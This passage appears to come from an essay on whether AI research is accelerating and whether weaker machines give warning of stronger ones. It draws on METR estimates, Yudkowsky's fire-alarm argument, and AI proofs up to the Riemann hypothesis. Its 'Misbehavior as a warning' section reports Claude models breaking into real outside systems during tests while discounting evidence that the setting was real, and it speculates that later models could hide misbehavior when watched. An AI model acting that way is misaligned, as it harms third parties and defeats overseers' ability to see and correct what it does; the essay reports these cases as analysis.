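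Output can also be a misleading measure. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that if the new code is as good as the old, coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and every line needs a fixed amount of other work, the amount written could only double even if coding took no time. Under those assumptions, an eightfold rise means people now do less other work per line or the extra lines are worth less. A reader replied to Kwa that faster coding lets a company test more ideas without finding good ones any more often. Others at METR also disagreed with Kwa.

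The timing also counts somewhat against the claim that AI caused the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share grew later. Progress can speed up with little help from AI, as it did when reasoning models arrived in 2024. Overcoming Bias' *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* suggests that a shift of training compute toward reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, could also explain Anthropic's figures. METR lists reasons its estimate might be too high, including the possibility that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow (German translation in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*).

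These doubts make 1.7 look more like a central guess than a measurement, but the evidence still points to an acceleration. METR's staff had not expected to find one. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of their conclusions. He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, though "it's hard to say exactly how much".

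### AI's share and money's share

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated. According to Noahpinion, they show that each unit of progress has cost more than the last, and they conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Rising costs are what one would expect if companies were buying much of the acceleration, though they don't prove that money caused it. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports a similar objection to METR's findings: Anthropic's spending on compute seems to be growing even faster than its models' abilities. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought that AI's help was probably too small to explain the jump at Claude Mythos, and that an unusually large rise in training compute might have contributed.

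METR saw the internal figures and is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. This rules out the simplest version of the objection for the trend as a whole. But money also buys experiments, staff, training tasks and AI labor. If a company spends ten times as much on running agents, its research may speed up because of both the AI and the money. The feedback loop depends on whether a better model produces more research from the same budget. If it doesn't, the acceleration will end when spending stops rising.

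The most direct test would be a randomized trial inside a company, in which some teams get the newest internal model and others the previous one, with equal staff and equal compute for experiments. METR's trials with software developers show why the trial should compare two models rather than work with and without AI. In early 2025, AI made developers 19% slower. In the later trial that produced the 1.04-fold estimate, returning developers were about 18% faster with AI, but that result was not clearly different from zero, and developers' reluctance to work without AI had distorted the sample. Comparing two models would avoid that problem because every team would have AI. It would also measure how much one improvement in the model speeds up the search for the next, which is the relevant step in the loop.

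Companies could also train small models with last year's methods and this year's, using the same compute. The difference in performance would measure progress in algorithms, without the effect of larger training runs. Some of that progress could still come from spending more on experiments, so someone would have to compare it with the growth in experimental compute and staff. If algorithms improved twice as fast as before while those inputs grew at their old pace, AI would be the most likely cause, but extra spending could explain much of the gain if the inputs also grew much faster.

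A slowdown in spending would also test whether progress depends on money or on AI. Progress that depends on money should slow soon after the budget for experiments levels off, while progress that depends on AI should continue for a while, with a further gain each time a better internal model comes into use. Comparing rivals that have similar models but different budgets would test the same thing without waiting for a slowdown.

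Outsiders can run tests like TasteVal, which hold compute fixed, but they can't see a company's budget for experiments. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends that laboratories track the automation of their own research in a standard format, because inferring it from outside would be far less reliable. METR had data on algorithmic efficiency, headcount and spending on agents, but most of the evidence it found useful is missing from the public version. McCandlish said in November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. A chart of spending on experiments and agents, with October 2025 set to 100, would show how fast each had grown without revealing how much the company spends.

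## Whether weaker machines give warning of stronger ones

Brooks thought people could see very capable machines coming without a company's internal charts, because they would already have lived with weaker ones. A month after Brooks published his essay, Yudkowsky argued that this experience would settle very little, because people would still be disagreeing about what the weaker machines meant when the dangerous one arrived.

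### Smoke without an alarm

Yudkowsky's *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017) starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley, in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke slowly entered the room. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time. In five of the eight groups of three, nobody reacted, even when the smoke made them cough. If each member of a trio had reacted independently at the 75% rate, somebody would have reacted in 98% of the groups. Instead, the students glanced at one another, saw people trying to look calm, and tried to look calm too.

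Yudkowsky expected AI to produce plenty of warning signs but nothing that works like a fire alarm. An alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, since most alarms are false. People leave anyway, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, and nobody looks foolish for going. He expected every sign from AI to be open to argument, so anyone who acted on one would risk looking foolish.

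Yudkowsky also doubted that experts would recognize the signs. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he ran the first reactor. These examples are hand-picked, and Yudkowsky admitted that people had also said "fifty years" when it really was fifty years. He argued that a breakthrough a few years away and one decades away feel the same to someone who doesn't yet see how to achieve it. People further from the leading project have even less chance of telling them apart.

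A commenter on the essay compared this to rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is twenty rolls, and it is still twenty after any number of failures, even just before the 1 comes up. Someone who plans to start preparing when the expected wait gets shorter will never start. Each machine in Brooks's sequence is closer to the goal than the last, so the sequence ought to be more informative than a die. But people can tell how close the goal is only if they know how many steps are left, and Yudkowsky expected that they still wouldn't know this after each breakthrough.

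A weaker machine is a useful warning only if it appears early enough for people to act and is more likely to appear when the stronger machine is close than when it is far off. Deep Blue's chess win in 1997 was not such a warning. Yudkowsky argued that AI's first impressive feats will be the ones whose difficulty people had overestimated most, so the win taught people more about chess than about AI. He thought AlphaGo was better evidence because its methods were more general, though he didn't know what date it implied. Another commenter noted that people respond to fire alarms partly because they have practiced since childhood, which suggests that people also need to decide beforehand how they will respond to a sign.

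### From the Olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics is the best test so far, because the steps have dates and computers can check many of the results. A few years ago, as djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, recalls, people were mocking frontier models for failing to multiply numbers reliably. Then came these results:

| Date | What AI did, alone or with mathematicians |
|---|---|
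| May 2025 | Slightly improved the best known solutions to 23 of 67 problems |
| July 2025 | Reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad |
| End of 2025 | Scored about 40% on FrontierMath |
| May 2026 | Disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points, open since 1946 |
| July 2026 | Found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture |
| September 2026 | Solved the Navier-Stokes problem, and by then scored 94% on FrontierMath |
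| October 2026 | Solved at least 372 open problems |
| November 2026 | Proved the Riemann hypothesis |

The first result came from AlphaEvolve, a Google system. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it also matched the best known solution on another 36 problems and fell short on the remaining handful. In January 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt judged that AI was at about the level of contest problems. *The Month AI Conquered Math* (Alberto, 2026) notes that this judgment was out of date by May. Litt may well have described the January models correctly, but it would be a mistake to treat such a description as a forecast.

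The last steps were closely related. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about the zeta function, whose zeros (the points where it equals zero) determine how the prime numbers are spread out. It states that all the zeros that matter lie on a single vertical line, where the real part is 1/2. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how an unreleased version of Claude tried to prove this on August 10 and failed. But the model did prove that at least 67.2% of these zeros lie on the line, up from the previous best of 41.6%.

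Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* responded that the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". That was reasonable as mathematics, since even if the figure reached 100%, there could still be infinitely many exceptions making up 0% of the total. But it was badly wrong as a guide to when the problem would be solved. The August result was weak evidence about the problem, but much better evidence of the machine's ability, because the machine had just beaten the specialists on one of their own questions.

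On October 6, OpenAI released a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, among hundreds of other results. The proof excluded zeros from a strip of constant width, whereas earlier proofs had excluded them only from a region that gets thinner with height. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, then proved the full hypothesis with Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) dates the discovery to November 15 and the announcement to November 20. The proof is 17 million lines of code in the proof-checking language Lean, and independent groups had confirmed it by the day after the announcement.

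### Surprised anyway

Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) points out that the November proof was not a complete surprise after the October one. Yet Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician who had never expected to see quasi-Riemann proved in his lifetime, called the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking". In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection that mathematicians began two days after OpenAI's release, Tim Santens wrote that he had thought of quasi-Riemann as complete science fiction.

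Forecasters did little better. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that in July, Metaculus users still expected a solution in the 2040s, and just before the announcement they expected one in 2035. Many of them don't keep their forecasts up to date, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier, but he doubts they were anywhere near 2026. As the weaker results came in, the forecast moved earlier by perhaps a decade, although the solution was only months away.

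This record strongly supports Brooks's claim that a series of weaker machines comes first. It counts most against his claim that people will therefore not be surprised. Mathematicians knew that AI was improving, and many expected it to solve famous problems one day, but people need to know when something will happen to prepare for it. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) describes the reaction of Hugo Duminil-Copin, who in 2022 won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics. He had expected a few of the open problems he had mentioned in public to be solved eventually, but OpenAI's model solved all the major ones at once, so knowing that AI was improving had not helped him plan.

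The claim that people see and use the weaker machines held up only moderately well. The results were public, but many mathematicians had not tried the models they could already use, so part of the surprise was avoidable. In The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London describes spending a day with GPT-5.5 Pro on routine work that would once have taken him weeks. He considered frontier models at least as good as a solid PhD student in his own area, and said that most mathematicians didn't realize this.

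But Timothy Gowers, another Fields medalist, predicted in 2000 that there would be a golden age in which computers did the duller parts of mathematics. He expected it to be short, because within a century computers would become good enough at proving theorems to transform pure research completely. He got the order of events right a quarter of a century in advance. Even so, he found it "not particularly pleasant" when GPT-5.6 Pro solved, on its first attempt, problems that he had spent a lot of time on.

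### A sign that people had named beforehand

Yudkowsky's 2017 essay comes close to describing October 2026. He imagined a sudden flood of papers in which AI met frightening intellectual challenges at an increasing pace. He thought that even then, sober people would only suggest that AGI might be 15 years away. He was too pessimistic about this, at least for specialists, since by November several forecasters expected AI to replace the best human researchers in 2027. But he correctly predicted that people would go on disagreeing.

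*What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* uses Olympiad gold as its typical example of an alarm, provided people widely agreed that general human-level reasoning would follow soon after. They never agreed on that, and AI won gold medals without setting off an alarm. The Riemann hypothesis was a stronger candidate. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky called it the one mathematical result that people had named in advance, over three decades, as the sign of dangerously advanced AI. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) gives an example from 2024, when the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland said that he would not want to meet an AI that could prove it, and that mathematicians' jobs would then be "the least of our problems".

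OpenAI had tried its model on about 4,000 problems and solved 372, so a skeptic could say that it had found the 9% that were easier than they looked. That objection doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named it as a target before seeing which problems AI could solve. Armstrong and Sotala had also used it as their example of a problem that needs insight, and in March the mathematician Terence Tao had said that it would probably need a new kind of mathematics.

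But early AI scientists had also named chess as a milestone in advance, and they were wrong about what it would mean. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* allows that the same could be true of this proof. The proof could be a sign that superintelligence is close, or the skill behind it may not extend much beyond mathematics and coding, leaving models that can solve the hardest problems but still struggle to plan a wedding. Others suggested that the hypothesis had been easier to prove than everyone thought. Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky, granted this but replied that much more efficient AI algorithms might also turn out to be easier to find than expected.

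Soares's reply is good, because research on algorithms is much more like mathematics than wedding planning is, and a company can test the results. This makes the proof a better warning about AI that does AI research than about AI in general, but it still doesn't tell us when such AI will arrive. And since nobody had agreed on what to do if an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, the proof started an argument instead of prompting people to act, as a real alarm would have.

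Some people did react. P versus NP is perhaps the only open problem of comparable standing, and within a week bettors on one market raised the probability that someone would settle it before 2028 from 5% to over 50%, at least a nineteenfold increase in the odds. Mowshowitz thought the old price had been too low but called the jump an overreaction.

### Coding agents in late 2025

Programmers had been through a milder version of this a year earlier. In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that AI agents did not yet work well enough to act as employees and that fixing them would take about a decade. In January 2026, he wrote that in November he had still been doing about 80% of his coding by hand, with the help of autocomplete, and that by December agents were doing about 80% of it. Cotra changed her mind about her software forecasts in seven weeks.

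The machines had changed much less than opinions of them had. If the time horizon was doubling every four months, it grew about 1.4-fold in two months, while the share of his coding that Karpathy gave to agents quadrupled in the same two months. Steady progress had a sudden effect once it reached the minimum that users needed, as it did with the first flights across the Atlantic. People who waited until their own work changed to revise their expectations were therefore bound to revise them late and all at once.

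Programmers adapted quickly once they were convinced, because they needed nobody's permission. This is the best example supporting Brooks's claim about adaptation, but it also undermines the reassurance he drew from it, because AI companies adapted too and used the agents to work on the next models.

### Misbehavior as a warning

Brooks's grumpy machines were supposed to warn people by behaving badly while they were still weak. The nearest real example comes from tests of hacking skills. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation but had mistakenly left them connected to the internet. Anthropic still judged that the models had behaved badly, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued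 their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered companies' systems during tests.

These models were trying too hard to finish an assignment and had no ill will toward anyone, so they were not grumpy in Brooks's sense. People who worry about machines with the wrong goals have long predicted this kind of failure, which makes it a more relevant warning than rudeness would have been. But the warning is open to dispute, because one can blame the testers' faulty setup and false instructions instead of the models. Similar incidents at three companies are harder to dismiss as one team's carelessness.

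On September 29, about three weeks after Anthropic's last disclosure, AI companies signed voluntary commitments with the White House. Reuters reported in December that six of them, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The order of events fits Brooks's account, in which people adjust the machines and their surroundings as they go. It doesn't show that the incidents caused the commitments, since the results in mathematics and the general speed of progress were also alarming people in September. The companies kept building stronger models while they arranged the audits.

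The lesson may also not carry over to later machines, because they might hide their misbehavior. Investigators could reconstruct what happened because these models had not tried to hide it. If companies report fewer incidents next year, they may have fixed the problem, or the models may have learned to tell when someone is watching.

### Has the world adapted?

Mathematicians have started to respond to AI's progress in their field. The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026) reports that some no longer end their papers with open conjectures, in case bots collect them, and that others publish early so that AI doesn't prove their results first. After the Navier-Stokes result in September, more than two dozen Fields medalists published an open letter criticizing the AI companies' approach, and OpenAI took advice from a new group of nine mathematicians before its October release. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's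 *Μαθηματικά και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that more than 300 people attended a hastily arranged meeting at the Royal Society in London in late October, and 700 more joined online.

Nearly all of this came after the shock. The advisory group is the clearest case of people using one event to prepare for the next, and it had less than a month to do so. Daily Maverick reported that one young mathematician had to rewrite a grant proposal due the following week, and another spent the morning after the release redrafting the research plan for his job applications. The profession used to judge candidates by the problems they solved, and it still has to work out how to judge them now.

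Duminil-Copin wept on the night of the release but recovered quickly. He compared himself to someone whose house has been destroyed, who naturally cries but can build another just as beautiful. He could adapt afterwards because a solved problem injures nobody, but adapting after a disaster would be much less use. Encryption relies on mathematical problems that nobody can solve quickly, so replacements need to be ready before it can be broken. There is no evidence that AI is close to breaking it, but the same roundup in The Week notes that the recent advances could leave less time to develop replacements.

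The wider economy has had much less to adapt to. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), estimated that building data centers had so far raised US output by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. Most of the money spent on data centers goes to imports. He called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". The 0.3% and 0.6% are one-time additions to the level of output, whereas Christiano's test for a slow takeoff requires growth of about 19% a year for four years.

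In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organizations than on AI's ability. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on checkable work and on open-ended work, which would help explain why mathematics changed so much sooner than offices did. Their view of deployment is close to Brooks's, but they are less reassuring about adaptation, which they don't expect to happen by itself. They call for institutional reform and consider society's resilience the most neglected defense against the risks.

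Their argument works well for effects that require many organizations to change how they operate. But in October, OpenAI put 722 papers online without needing any hospital, court or factory to adopt anything, and by the next morning people who had spent years on the problems in those papers no longer had them to solve. Institutions can't slow an effect that one company can produce alone. Slow change elsewhere also weakens Brooks's argument, because people whose work and daily lives have hardly changed have gained little of the experience he expected them to have.

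### Machines that the public never meets

Many of the strongest results of 2026 came from models that nobody outside the companies that built them could use. An internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture in May. Another solved the Navier-Stokes problem, only the second Millennium Prize Problem to be solved, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that the solution took 88 hours and that OpenAI used the same model for the October papers. An unreleased Claude model produced the Riemann proof.

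The companies published these results quickly, so outsiders learned that such machines existed, but they learned far less about what the machines could not do. OpenAI published its model's internal reasoning for only ten of the 372 problems, and gave no data about which of the other 3,600 or so it had failed to solve. Forecasters needed that data to judge how long harder problems would last. If the model had failed mostly on the most famous problems, that would have been a reason to expect the Riemann hypothesis to last a while, but if it had failed more or less at random and might have succeeded with a longer attempt, that would have been a reason to expect a proof or disproof sooner.

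The solutions also took little effort. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a single model that averaged about three hours of computing per solution, working mostly from one prompt that told it to resolve the problem even if the problem was open. An outsider who knew in September that a few hours and a generic instruction could settle decades-old questions would have expected much more from a determined attempt by an expert. OpenAI's staff could have known this before October 6, but hardly anyone else could.

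In his 2017 essay, Yudkowsky pictured the first nuclear reactor already running in a squash court in Chicago while people outside still thought it was fifty years away. Alpöge similarly found his proof late on November 15, but the forecast on Metaculus was still 2035 for the next five days. He had asked Anthropic's chief executive whether he could announce the proof, since the company was about to make news with its stock market debut. Mowshowitz also reports that when someone asked Claude for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window, it answered 0.05%. The biggest mistake in that estimate was leaving out the possibility that the person was asking because the proof had already been found.
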